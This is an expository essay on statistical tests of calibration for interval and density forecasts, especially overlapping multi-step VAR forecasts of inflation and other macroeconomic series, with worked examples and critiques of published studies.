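Peter Christoffersen published the standard tests for interval forecasts in 1998. They use the sequence of hits ($I_t = 1$) and misses ($I_t = 0$) and the nominal coverage $p$. Conditional coverage is correct if the probability of a hit equals $p$ whatever was known at the forecast origin. For one-month forecasts, this makes the hits independent.

The test of unconditional coverage looks only at the number of hits. With $n_1$ hits, $n_0$ misses and a hit rate of $\hat\pi = n_1/(n_0+n_1)$, the statistic is

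$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[n_1 \ln\frac{\hat\pi}{p} + n_0 \ln\frac{1-\hat\pi}{1-p}\right].$$

The test statistic is a likelihood ratio that compares the probability of the hit record at the observed hit rate with its probability at the nominal rate $p$. If the hits are independent and the true coverage is $p$, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples.

The independence test asks whether a hit is as likely after a miss as after a hit. Let $n_{ij}$ count the times that result $i$ was followed by result $j$, let $\hat\pi_i = n_{i1}/(n_{i0}+n_{i1})$ be the hit rate after result $i$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the hit rate over all these pairs. Then

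$$LR_{ind} = 2\sum_{i=0}^{1}\left[n_{i1}\ln\frac{\hat\pi_i}{\bar\pi} + n_{i0}\ln\frac{1-\hat\pi_i}{1-\bar\pi}\right],$$

again with a critical value of 3.84. The test of conditional coverage adds the two, $LR_{cc} = LR_{uc} + LR_{ind}$, and its critical value is 5.99.

If 216 of 240 one-month outcomes fall inside their 90% bands, coverage is exactly 90% and $LR_{uc}$ is zero. But if 12 of the 24 misses came directly after another miss, $LR_{ind}$ is about 30 and the bands fail the independence test. Their coverage was right on average, but after a miss, the next band missed half the time.

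The independence test checks only one kind of predictability. Misses could also be more common when inflation is high, or when the model issues an unusually narrow band. Tsyplakov formalizes this by defining calibration relative to an information set, the facts that the examiner can use. An outsider who evaluates the inflation forecasts of Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, lacks the bank's internal information but can check whether the misses are related to the forecasts themselves or to any statistic published before them. Forecasts that are ideal given everything the bank knew will pass all such checks, so a failure on one of them is evidence against the forecasts even though the outsider knows less than the bank did.

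### Why misses cluster at 24 months

Tsyplakov notes that most tests of this kind are suited mainly to one-step-ahead forecasts made with the full history of the series. Forecasts at longer horizons can't be treated as independent coin tosses, because 24-month forecasts made $k$ months apart share $24-k$ months of shocks. If shocks have permanent effects, as in a random walk, the correlation between the errors is $1-k/24$, or 0.96 for consecutive months.

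Hits are less strongly correlated than errors, because a hit depends on the size of the error and not on its sign, but they are still far from independent. For a random walk and a perfect 90% band, 76% of misses are followed by another miss, compared with 10% if hits were independent. With 240 monthly forecasts, this gives an independence statistic of about 77, so the test will almost always reject a correct model.

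The dependence between errors in 24-month forecasts ends when the forecasts are issued 24 months apart, because the forecaster then knows the earlier outcome before issuing the later band. At shorter gaps, the strength of the dependence varies with the persistence of the series. If a shock's effect in each month is only 0.3 times its effect in the month before, as it might be for monthly growth, errors in forecasts issued one month apart have a correlation of 0.3, even though the forecasts share 23 months of shocks. The dependence is much stronger for interest rates and annual inflation.

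### A hit rate of 75% over twenty years

Suppose the 240 origins produce 180 hits, so the 90% bands covered 75% of outcomes. The statistic for unconditional coverage is

$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[180\ln\frac{0.75}{0.90} + 60\ln\frac{0.25}{0.10}\right] = 2\,(-32.8 + 55.0) \approx 44.$$

If the hits were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/240}$, or 1.9 percentage points. The shortfall of 15 points would then be 7.7 standard errors, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in ten billion samples.

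But twenty years of forecast origins contain only ten that are 24 months apart. With ten independent forecasts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.09/10}$, or 9.5 points, so the same shortfall is 1.6 standard errors, which is not enough to reject the model at the usual 5% level.

Ten is somewhat too pessimistic, because the forecasts in between do add information. The variance of the hit rate is

$$\frac{0.09}{240}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{23}\left(1-\frac{k}{240}\right) r_k\right],$$

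where $r_k$ is the correlation between hits $k$ months apart. For a random walk with a perfect band, $r_k$ falls from 0.74 at one month to 0.49 at four months and 0.16 at twelve. The bracket equals 11.2, so the 240 forecasts are worth about 21 independent ones. The standard error is 6.5 points and the shortfall is 2.3 standard errors.

Under a normal distribution, the chance of a shortfall that large is about 1%. The true chance is probably higher because misses come in runs. One large shock can push as many as 24 consecutive outcomes, a tenth of the sample, outside their bands. If the miss rate instead follows a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is about 3%. The record is therefore fair evidence that the bands are too narrow, but much weaker evidence than a statistic of 44 suggests.

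At the 12-month horizon, 240 forecasts of a random walk provide about as much information as 41 independent ones, and a hit rate of 75% is 3.2 standard errors below the nominal rate. Tests at 12 months therefore have much more power than tests at 24 months on the same data.

### Allowing for the overlap

The most common remedy is a standard error that is robust to autocorrelation. The Newey-West method replaces the variance of a single hit with

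$$\hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{k}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k,$$

where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the sample covariance between hits $k$ months apart. The forecaster then compares the shortfall with $\sqrt{\hat V/n}$, where $n$ is the number of forecasts.

The result depends heavily on the number of lags $L$. A popular automatic rule sets $L$ to $4(n/100)^{2/9}$, rounded down, which gives 4 lags for 240 forecasts. For the random walk, four lags capture less than a third of the variance, so the standard error is little more than half the right size. With 23 lags, the declining weights still make the standard error about 11% too small, even if every covariance is exactly right. In practice the forecaster has to estimate those 23 covariances from about ten separate stretches of history, so tests of this kind tend to reject correct models too often. If every band contains the outcome,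 the estimated variance is zero and the test statistic can't be computed.

Another approach is to keep only forecasts 24 months apart. The 240 origins split into 24 interleaved series of ten, and within each series the hits of a calibrated model are independent, so an exact binomial test applies. The test has low power. At the 5% level, it rejects a band as too narrow only if at least four of the ten forecasts miss, which happens just 22% of the time when true coverage is 75%. The likelihood-ratio test can never reject a band for being too wide, because ten hits out of ten give a statistic of only 2.1.

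The result can also depend on which month the series starts in. Picking the series with the most misses is invalid unless the test allows for having looked at all 24. The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 24. The test then rejects only if at least one series has five or more misses out of ten.

The block bootstrap keeps all the forecasts. It draws blocks of consecutive hits and misses at random, joins them into artificial records, and uses the spread of their hit rates as the standard error. The blocks need to be at least 24 months long to preserve the dependence, so with 240 forecasts each artificial record has at most ten blocks, and the dependence is still broken where they join. The resulting variance is close to the Newey-West figure for the same length and is too small for the same reason. Longer blocks reduce that bias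 but leave fewer blocks to draw. If the sample contains no inflation surge like that of the 1970s, the artificial records won't contain one either.

A forecaster can also simulate artificial histories from the fitted VAR, repeat the out-of-sample exercise on each, and count how often the hit rate is as low as the actual one. This handles the overlap correctly at any horizon, but the null hypothesis is then that the fitted VAR is the true model of the economy. For tests of equal accuracy between models, Clark and McCracken found that bootstrap critical values gave about the right rejection rate, and that some of these methods also seemed to work for iterated forecasts at longer horizons. Their simulations did not include coverage tests.

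The independence test needs a separate correction. It can compare each hit with the one 24 months earlier instead of the previous one, because hits that far apart should be unrelated if the model is calibrated. Consecutive pairs still overlap, so the test also needs robust standard errors or interleaved series.

### Bands for the G7 from a single origin

Strong claims about 24-month calibration can be based on little evidence. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting for the G7 countries under Uncertainty Shocks*, Sengupta, Singh and Chakraborty (2025) forecast unemployment, the exchange rate, a short-term interest rate, the oil price and inflation for each G7 country. Their Bayesian VAR also includes four newspaper-based uncertainty indices, one of which measures geopolitical risk. They call the 24-month bands well calibrated because the outcomes fell inside them in a majority of cases.

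The model's training data end in March 2022 and the full data set ends in March 2024, so the 24-month results appear to come from one forecast origin, although the paper describes its design as a rolling window. This gives one 24-month outcome for each of 35 combinations of country and variable. Only 27 of the series are distinct, because the oil price is the same for all seven countries and France, Germany and Italy share the euro area interest rate. All 27 outcomes come from the same two years of high inflation and rising interest rates, so they are closer to one independent observation than to 27.

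A majority of hits is compatible with well-calibrated 50% bands but also with bands that are far too wide. Sengupta and colleagues report neither a coverage rate nor a coverage test. The widths suggest that some bands were too wide. The average band was 36.0 wide for French unemployment and 55.5 wide for Japanese inflation. If those figures are percentage points, the bands are too wide to be useful, since French unemployment stayed between 6.5% and 13.2% from 1995 to 2024, and Japanese inflation between −2.6% and 4.4%.

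The bands also leave out sources of uncertainty that the paper's method includes. The paper describes a full simulation that draws the parameters for each path, but the intervals it reports are plug-in bands, which hold the parameters fixed. It also reuses the last 24 months of training data as the future values of the uncertainty indices, as if those values were known. With a single forecast origin, one cannot tell how much the narrowing from these omissions offsets whatever made some of the bands so wide.

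### 68% bands and an 84% test

Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025) ran a much fuller exercise in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*. They forecast US output growth, inflation, the federal funds rate and a credit spread (the gap between corporate and government bond yields) with VARs whose coefficients and shock sizes drift over time. In the benchmark model each parameter follows its own random walk, and in two alternatives a few common factors drive most of the drift. They estimate the models on an expanding window of quarterly data and evaluate the forecasts from 1980 to 2013. The bands have nominal coverage of 68%.

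Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues describe coverage as quite close to 68% for all variables and horizons, though too high for output and inflation at horizons of one year or more. They also report that Christoffersen's tests often reject, especially at eight quarters. The table shows the benchmark model's results at eight quarters, with a recalculated coverage statistic in the fifth column.

| Series | Lags | Coverage | Coverage statistic, as reported | Coverage statistic against 68% | Independence statistic |
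|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 | 82% | 0.45 | 8.9 | 5.24 |
| Inflation | 2 | 83% | 0.16 | 10.4 | 0.48 |
| Federal funds rate | 2 | 70% | 11.66 | 0.2 | 41.20 |
| Credit spread | 2 | 69% | 13.32 | 0.1 | 42.53 |
| Output growth | 5 | 99% | 26.00 | 65.2 | 0.02 |
| Inflation | 5 | 98% | 20.97 | 58.4 | 0.08 |
| Federal funds rate | 5 | 81% | 0.88 | 7.5 | 29.95 |
| Credit spread | 5 | 92% | 5.11 | 31.6 | 11.52 |

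The reported coverage test statistics are inconsistent with the reported coverage rates. With two lags, the funds rate and credit spread bands cover almost exactly 68% of outcomes but fail the test, while the output and inflation bands cover more than 80% and pass. The statistics match, to two decimals, a test of 84% coverage on 97 forecasts. For example, the statistic is 26.00 when 96 of the 97 outcomes fall inside the band and 20.97 when 95 do. The tests probably used 84% instead of 68% by mistake, since the upper end of a central 68% band is the 84% quantile. They also seem to use only part of the evaluation period, which contains 134 quarters.

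The fifth column gives the statistics for the same hits with a nominal coverage of 68%, which reverses most of the test results. The slip also affects the one-quarter results, including the paper's conclusion that inflation forecasts generally attain correct coverage. With five lags, the benchmark's inflation bands covered 82% of outcomes one quarter ahead. The reported statistic is 0.16, but it is 10.4 when the nominal coverage is 68%. The recalculated figures treat the hits as independent, so they overstate the evidence at eight quarters. However, in the paper's separate comparison of coverage with 68%, which uses Newey-West standard errors, the two-lag output and inflation bands also cover significantly too much at that horizon.

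Overlap inflates the independence statistics, although they do not depend on the nominal coverage rate. According to the paper, hits $h$ quarters ahead may be autocorrelated up to $h-1$ quarters, but it mentions no adjustment to the test for this. A perfectly calibrated 68% band would produce an independence statistic of about 29 for 97 quarterly forecasts of a random walk eight quarters ahead. The statistics are higher for the funds rate (41) and the credit spread (43), but overlap could account for most of both values. The low values for output growth are not surprising, because shocks to growth fade quickly.

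Forecasts one quarter ahead do not overlap, so the independence test works as intended. The benchmark passes it for all four series with either two or five lags. The model with common factors fails it for the funds rate, with statistics of 9.13 at two lags and 13.33 at five, so its funds rate misses cluster.

None of the eight bands in the table is overconfident. The five-lag model has 94 drifting parameters, and each one adds uncertainty as the horizon lengthens. Its 68% band for output growth eight quarters ahead is 5.5 points wide on average, compared with 1.7 points for the two-lag model. The common factors narrow the five-lag band to 4.2 points, and it still covers 96% of outcomes.

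## Testing the whole predictive distribution

A hit count records only whether each outcome fell inside the band. An outcome just outside a 90% band counts the same as one three band-widths away, and the count does not measure the coverage of the model's 50% bands. Tests of the whole predictive distribution use where each outcome fell in that distribution, so they can extract more information from the same forecasts. This matters at long horizons because twenty years of data contain few independent forecasts.

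### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is its cumulative probability under the forecast. If $F_t$ is the predictive distribution function for month $t$, then

$$u_t = F_t(y_t).$$

For a VAR simulated with 10,000 paths, the PIT is the share of paths that ended below the outcome. Suppose the forecast for inflation is normal with mean 2.5% and standard deviation 1.2 points. If inflation turns out to be 4.1%, about 9,090 paths lie below it and the PIT is 0.909. The central 90% band contains the outcome when the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Other bands correspond to other PIT ranges, so one set of PITs gives the coverage of every band.

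If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs are uniform between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, another tenth between the 10% and 20% quantiles, and so on. Francis Diebold, Todd Gunther and Anthony Tay introduced the PIT to economics in 1998. They drew a histogram of the PITs, usually with ten bars, and looked for departures from a flat line. The shares below are for normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 1.

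| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard deviation 20% too small | 15% | 16% | 15% |
| Standard deviation 25% too large | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Centre 0.5 too low | 4% | 18% | 22% |

Bands that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram because too many outcomes land in the tails of the forecast. Bands that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and a biased forecast gives a slope. These shapes do not identify the fault with certainty, since a forecast whose centre is too low in some years and too high in others also gives a U.

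A PIT histogram is easy to overinterpret. If each of ten bars has its own 95% limits, a calibrated forecast has roughly a 40% chance of at least one bar falling outside them. The limits also assume that the PITs are independent.

### Normal scores and Berkowitz's test

Many tests transform the PIT again, into a normal score:

$$z_t = \Phi^{-1}(u_t),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the inflation example the score is 1.33, which is the forecast error divided by the predictive standard deviation. The two are the same whenever the forecast is normal. For a forecast of any other shape, the scores are still standard normal if the forecast is calibrated, so one test works for all of them. Bands that are too narrow give scores with a variance above 1.

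Berkowitz (2001), in *Testing Density Forecasts, with Applications to Risk Management*, proposed a likelihood ratio test on these scores because the existing methods tended to have low power, meaning that they often failed to reject bad forecasts. The test fits an autoregression with one lag,

$$z_t = \mu + \rho z_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Calibrated one-month forecasts have $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0$. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood and hats mark the estimates, the statistic is

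$$2\,[\ell(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma, \hat\rho) - \ell(0, 1, 0)],$$

and its 5% critical value is 7.81, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For independent scores with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the statistic is approximately $n(s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. A hundred scores with a variance of 1.56 give 11.6, which rejects calibration.

Other tests check only whether the scores have the shape of a normal distribution. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, examined one by Jushan Bai and Serena Ng that uses skewness and kurtosis and allows for serial correlation. If a forecast is normal but has the wrong variance, its scores are still normal, so the test cannot detect that its bands are too narrow. In Knüppel's simulations, the test rejected such forecasts about 5% of the time, no more often than it rejected calibrated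 ones.

### What overlap does to these tests

PITs of multi-month forecasts are serially correlated even if the predictive distributions are correct, for the same reason that misses cluster. In a linear model with normal shocks, the normal score of an $h$-month forecast is a weighted sum of the last $h$ shocks, so the scores have the same autocorrelations as the forecast errors.

Tests that assume independence often reject well-calibrated multi-step forecasts. With 240 calibrated 24-month forecasts of a random walk, an ordinary test of whether the scores average zero would reject 68% of the time instead of 5%. Berkowitz's original test would reject almost always, since any serial correlation counts against the forecasts. Knüppel notes that several published studies nevertheless apply tests that assume independence to multi-step forecasts, and that it is unclear what their p-values mean.

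The usual repair is to let Berkowitz's test estimate $\rho$ freely and check only the mean and variance:

$$2\,[\ell(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma, \hat\rho) - \ell(0, \sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}, \hat\rho)].$$

The value $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ gives the scores a total variance of 1. The 5% critical value is 5.99, with two degrees of freedom. This version is easy to compute and common in studies of macroeconomic forecasts, but it misrepresents the pattern of correlation. In a one-lag autoregression the correlation fades gradually without reaching zero, whereas in overlapping forecasts it ends after $h-1$ months. For the 24-month random walk, an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.96 implies that serial correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 47. The true factor is 24, so in large samples the test rejects too rarely. Knüppel found the same problem in a milder case, where the scores were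 correlated only with their immediate neighbours. The test rejected calibrated forecasts 2.3% of the time, however large the sample. In small samples with strong persistence it rejected too often, at a rate of 9.4% for calibrated forecasts.

*A Likelihood Ratio and Markov Chain-Based Method to Evaluate Density Forecasting* (2019) tests the distribution and the dependence together, without assuming an autoregression or any other form for the dynamics. The test suits one-month forecasts better than 24-month ones, because dependence is not a fault in 24-month forecasts.

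### Knüppel's raw-moments test

Knüppel's own test allows for any pattern of serial correlation and has standard critical values. It works as follows.

1. Compute the PITs and standardize them as $y_t = \sqrt{12}\,(u_t - \tfrac12)$. If the forecasts are calibrated, $y_t$ is uniform with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Average $y_t$, $y_t^2$, $y_t^3$ and $y_t^4$ over the $T$ forecasts. These are the first four raw moments, and calibration implies the values 0, 1, 0 and 1.8.
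3. Put the four differences between the averages and these values into a vector $D$.
4. Estimate the long-run covariance matrix $\Omega$ of the four series, which adds up their covariances at all lags. Knüppel uses a kernel estimator, a relative of the Newey-West method, with an automatic rule for the number of lags.
5. Compute $T\,D'\,\Omega^{-1}D$ and reject calibration at the 5% level if it exceeds 9.49, the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

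A refinement makes the test more reliable. For calibrated forecasts, the long-run covariance between an odd moment and an even one is exactly zero, so the test can treat the two pairs separately and add the results. With only the first two moments, the refined statistic is

$$T\left[\frac{(\overline{y})^2}{\omega_1} + \frac{(\overline{y^2}-1)^2}{\omega_2}\right],$$

where bars mark averages and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the long-run variances of $y_t$ and $y_t^2$. The critical value is 5.99.

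Overconfidence raises the second moment of $y_t$. If the predictive standard deviation is 20% too small, the average of $y_t^2$ is 1.25 instead of 1. With 100 independent forecasts, $\omega_2$ is 0.8 and the statistic is $100 \times 0.25^2/0.8 = 7.8$, so the test rejects calibration. If overlap between forecasts made $\omega_2$ fifteen times larger, the same average would give a statistic of only 0.5, too small to reject.

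The test uses standardized PITs rather than normal scores because the fourth power of a normal score varies so much that the chi-squared approximation fails. With 200 forecasts, the four-moment tests on normal scores rejected between 13% and 35% of calibrated forecasts. On standardized PITs, the refined four-moment test rejected at most 7.3%, and far fewer than 5% in short, persistent samples. An outcome beyond every simulated path also has a PIT of exactly 0 or 1, which makes its normal score infinite but leaves its standardized PIT finite.

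The simulations also show how often the tests detect overconfidence. The table reports results for normal forecasts whose standard deviation is two-thirds of the true value, so that a 90% band covers 73% of outcomes. Knüppel adjusted the critical values so that each test rejects calibrated forecasts exactly 5% of the time.

| Serial correlation of scores | Forecasts | Berkowitz, mean and variance | Two raw moments | Four raw moments |
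|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 96% | 68% | 43% |
| Autoregression, 0.9 | 100 | 55% | 7% | 1% |
| Autoregression, 0.9 | 200 | 83% | 34% | 4% |
| Autoregression, 0.9 | 500 | 99% | 92% | 62% |

With 200 persistent forecasts, the four-moment test rejected these badly overconfident bands less often than it rejected calibrated ones. This is probably partly because, in step 4, Knüppel measures the covariances around the values that calibration implies, so a persistent departure from those values inflates $\Omega$ and shrinks the statistic. Subtracting the sample averages instead would raise the power but make the test reject too many calibrated forecasts. Berkowitz's test does much better in the table, but the scores there follow the autoregression it assumes.

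The 200-forecast row is the closest to a 24-month VAR forecast. Its scores give about as much information about the variance as 21 independent scores would. The scores from twenty years of monthly 24-month forecasts of a random walk give only about as much as 15. Knüppel recommends the four-moment test when persistence is moderate or the sample is not too small, and accepts that Berkowitz's test may be better otherwise.

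Knüppel's forecast bands for the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the dollar had the opposite fault. The forecasts assumed no change, with normal bands estimated from the previous eight years of errors, and 385 forecasts were evaluated at each horizon. The normal scores had a variance of about 0.78, so the bands were roughly 13% too wide. The four-moment test rejected calibration at two and three months but not at four and five, although the variance was almost the same at all four horizons. The loss of power from overlapping forecasts could explain the difference.

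### Judging the model and its estimation together

A different family of tests compares the whole distribution of the PITs with the uniform distribution. Let $\hat G(r)$ be the share of PITs at or below $r$, which should be close to $r$ for every $r$ between 0 and 1. With $P$ forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic takes the largest gap, and the Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps:

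$$\kappa = \sqrt{P}\,\max_r |\hat G(r) - r|, \qquad C = P\int_0^1 (\hat G(r) - r)^2\,dr.$$

For one-step forecasts, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, give 5% critical values of 1.339 for $\kappa$, compared with the textbook 1.36, and 0.460 for $C$. The $\kappa$ test can be done graphically by plotting $\hat G(r)$ against the 45-degree line and rejecting if it is more than $1.339/\sqrt{P}$ from the line at any $r$. Because this limit applies to all values of $r$ jointly, the test avoids the problem of reading a histogram bar by bar.

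For multi-step forecasts the critical values depend on the serial correlation, so the forecaster has to simulate them. Each $r$ on a fine grid gives a series that equals $1-r$ when the PIT is at or below $r$ and $-r$ otherwise. The forecaster estimates the long-run covariances of these series with the Newey-West method, draws many sets of normal variables with those covariances, and computes $\kappa$ and $C$ for each draw. The critical values are the 95th percentiles of the simulated $\kappa$ and $C$. In simulations of two-step forecasts with mild serial correlation of about 0.2, the tests rejected between 5% and 14% of calibrated forecasts. The paper has no simulations for 12 and 24 months, where forecasts overlap far more.

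Rossi and Sekhposyan use old statistics to test a different hypothesis from the usual one. In earlier work by Valentina Corradi and Norman Swanson, the null hypothesis is that the model is correct at its limiting parameter values, which the estimates would approach in an endless sample, so the test statistic has to allow for estimation error. Rossi and Sekhposyan instead test whether the predictive distribution, exactly as the forecaster issued it from a model estimated on the latest $R$ observations, matches the true distribution of the outcome, so a forecast based on poor estimates fails.

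The 24-month plug-in band from the AR(1) example covered only about 84% of outcomes. A test of the model at its limiting parameters should still pass the model, since nothing is wrong with it, but a test of the forecasts as issued should reject them given enough data, as Tsyplakov's black-box approach requires. A Bayesian band that includes parameter uncertainty is also easier to test as issued, because the forecaster does not need to know how the estimates vary from sample to sample.

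The theory behind this approach keeps the window length $R$ fixed while the number of forecasts grows, so it covers rolling estimation windows but not expanding ones. It covers direct but not iterated multi-step forecasts, and it excludes series with unit roots, such as random walks. A model can pass with one window length and fail with another. The null hypothesis is also a little artificial. To make it hold exactly in simulated data, Rossi and Sekhposyan had to add a term to the data's mean that depends on the forecaster's own estimates.

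Their main application is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey in which US economists give probabilities for ranges of inflation and output growth. They fitted a normal distribution to the average probabilities from 1981 to 2011. Inflation one year ahead always stayed inside the 90% band, so a hit count would have suggested only that the bands were too wide. The PITs showed that the forecasts were also biased, because inflation was on average 0.69 percentage points below the forecast. The forecasts passed the test once they were shifted down by that amount, though nobody could have known the size of the shift in advance.

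The survey results use critical values for independent PITs, although four successive quarterly forecasts concern the same calendar year. The rejection for inflation holds even after allowing for this dependence. The current-year inflation statistic is 3.98, which corresponds to a largest gap of 0.36 over 122 quarters, and it would still be about 2.0 if only the 31 separate years counted. The rejection for current-year output growth, with a statistic of 1.53, would not hold under the same correction.

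### When calibration changes over time

Bands that are too wide in a calm decade and too narrow in a turbulent one may give a flat PIT histogram overall, because the opposite errors cancel. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, developed a test for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the PITs are uniform at every date rather than on average.

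Let $S(\tau, r)$ be the sum, over the first fraction $\tau$ of the forecasts, of the same series as before ($1-r$ or $-r$), divided by $\sqrt{P}$. The test computes

$$Q(\tau, r) = [S(\tau, r) - \tau S(1, r)]^2 + S(1, r)^2.$$

The first term is large if the PITs behave differently before and after the split, and the second is large if they are not uniform over the full sample. The statistic is the largest value of $Q$ over split points between 15% and 85% of the sample and over the chosen values of $r$. The split with the largest value also gives a rough date for the change. Another version sums the values of $Q$ instead of taking the largest. The forecaster simulates the critical values, again using an estimate of the long-run covariances.

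The extra term reduces the test's power only slightly when the fault is constant. In one such simulation with 100 forecasts, the test rejected 50% of the time, against 52% for the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When the mean and standard deviation of the data jumped and later fell, it rejected 66% of the time, against 52%. All these simulations used one-step forecasts. The 2013 test also evaluates the model at its limiting parameter values and corrects for estimation error, so a plug-in band could pass it for the reason given above.

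In the survey data, the test found a break in the current-year inflation forecasts in 1979, when Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve. The forecasts were much better calibrated before then, and afterwards the forecasters greatly overstated the risk of extreme inflation. A single histogram for 1968 to 2011 hides this change. The paper's grid for $r$ runs only from 0.1 to 0.9, so the test does not separately check the outer 5% tails, which determine the coverage of a 90% band.

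### Why a common test misses overconfidence

Suppose a forecaster's predictive standard deviations are 20% too small and everything else is right. A 90% band then extends 1.316 true standard deviations each way instead of 1.645 and covers 81% of outcomes, so misses are nearly twice as common as they should be. The normal scores have a variance of $1/0.8^2 = 1.56$.

The distribution of the PITs looks much less alarming. The share of PITs at or below $r$ is $\Phi(0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(r))$, which differs from $r$ by at most 0.054, at $r = 0.13$ and $r = 0.87$. At $r = 0.13$, about 18% of the PITs lie below a point that should have 13% below it. The gap shrinks to zero at the median because the forecast is centred correctly. The 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, $1.36/\sqrt{P}$ for $P$ forecasts, equals 0.054 at about 640 forecasts.

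The same calculation for other tests gives the number of independent forecasts at which the fault, without sampling noise, would bring the test statistic to its 5% critical value.

| Test | Independent forecasts |
|---|---|
| Variance of normal scores (likelihood ratio) | 33 |
| Hit count for 90% bands (likelihood ratio) | 54 |
| Berkowitz, original version | 67 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 306 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, outer quarters of the distribution only | 418 |
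| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 640 |

The table exaggerates the disadvantage of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because noise alone gives $\kappa$ an average of about 0.87 and overconfidence only has to supply the rest of the critical value. With 640 forecasts, the test would reject at least 79% of the time, but the variance test reaches 80% with about 75 forecasts. Even the hit count does better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, because it tests the part of the distribution that overconfidence distorts.

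In one of Rossi and Sekhposyan's 2016 simulations, the outcomes have fat tails (a Student t with five degrees of freedom) and the forecast is normal with a standard deviation 77% of the true one, so a 90% band covers 84% of outcomes. With 960 one-step forecasts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected in 49% of samples and the Cramér–von Mises test in 44%, even though a hit rate of 84% over 960 independent forecasts is about six standard errors below 90%.

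A pass therefore means little in a short sample. Rossi and Sekhposyan also tested 80 one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts from a standard macroeconomic model. The forecasts passed with a largest gap of 0.14, just under the critical gap of 0.15 for a sample of that size. Normal forecasts with a standard deviation only 53% of the true value also have a gap of about 0.15, and their 90% bands cover only 62% of outcomes.

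Even the better tests have low power at long horizons. With 240 monthly forecasts of a random walk, a variance test that allows for overlap would detect the 20% error roughly 45% of the time at 12 months and 30% at 24. Getting the equivalent of 75 independent forecasts would take about 50 years of monthly forecasts at 12 months and about 100 years at 24.

### Scoring rules

Forecasters often compare models by their average scores. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by reporting it. Forecasters commonly use three proper rules for VARs.

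Carriero and colleagues compared iterated and direct forecasts using the log predictive score, $\ln p_t(y_t)$, where higher is better. Pajor and colleagues cite a result that this score is the only smooth, proper scoring rule that depends solely on the probability given to the observed outcome.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F_t(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y_t\}\right)^2 dx = E|X - y_t| - \tfrac12 E|X - X'|,$$

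where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better. The score is in the units of the variable, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error. It is easy to compute from a VAR's simulated paths.

The interval score applies to a single band $[L, U]$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$:

$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(L - y_t)^+ + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y_t - U)^+,$$

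where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Lower is again better. The score charges for the band's width and, for a 90% band, adds 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it.

Like the log score, the other two reward both calibration and sharpness, so a better score can come from either. Knüppel borrows an example in which the outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, one of which some forecasters can observe in advance. Forecasters who cannot observe it should report a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Those who can should report one centred on the observed value, with variance 1. Both forecasts are calibrated, and the second is sharper. If a third forecaster also observed that variable but reported a standard deviation of 0.8, the forecast would be sharper still but overconfident.

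| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% band | Log score | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, calibrated | 90% | −1.42 | 0.564 | 4.13 |
| Informed, overconfident | 81% | −1.48 | 0.570 | 4.39 |
| Uninformed, calibrated | 90% | −1.77 | 0.798 | 5.83 |

The overconfident forecaster does better than the uninformed one on every score, even though only the uninformed one's bands have correct coverage. Its better information about the centre of the distribution outweighs the error of making its bands too narrow. A VAR that scores better than a simple benchmark may do so for the same reason.

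The CRPS penalizes overconfidence especially lightly. Reporting a standard deviation 20% too small makes it only 1% worse, compared with 6% for the interval score, so choosing the model with the lowest CRPS does little to prevent bands that are too narrow.

In simulations with a known true model, Pajor and colleagues found that a less adequate model could have the highest multi-step log score. The true model ranked above it once they also counted how each new observation changed the odds between the models.

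## Monitoring calibration as new data arrive

A central bank that runs a VAR every month gets a new outcome every month. The tests of Christoffersen, Berkowitz and Knüppel have the right false-alarm rate only if the forecaster fixes the evaluation period in advance and tests once. In practice people test when the forecasts start to look bad, or they test every month and act on the first rejection, which statisticians call optional stopping.

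### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Suppose a model's one-month forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and after every month the forecaster tests at the 5% level whether the normal scores so far have mean zero. The chance of at least one false rejection is 5% after the first month, 25% after 20 months and 37% after 100. If monitoring never ends, a false rejection is certain, because random fluctuation eventually carries the average past the critical value.

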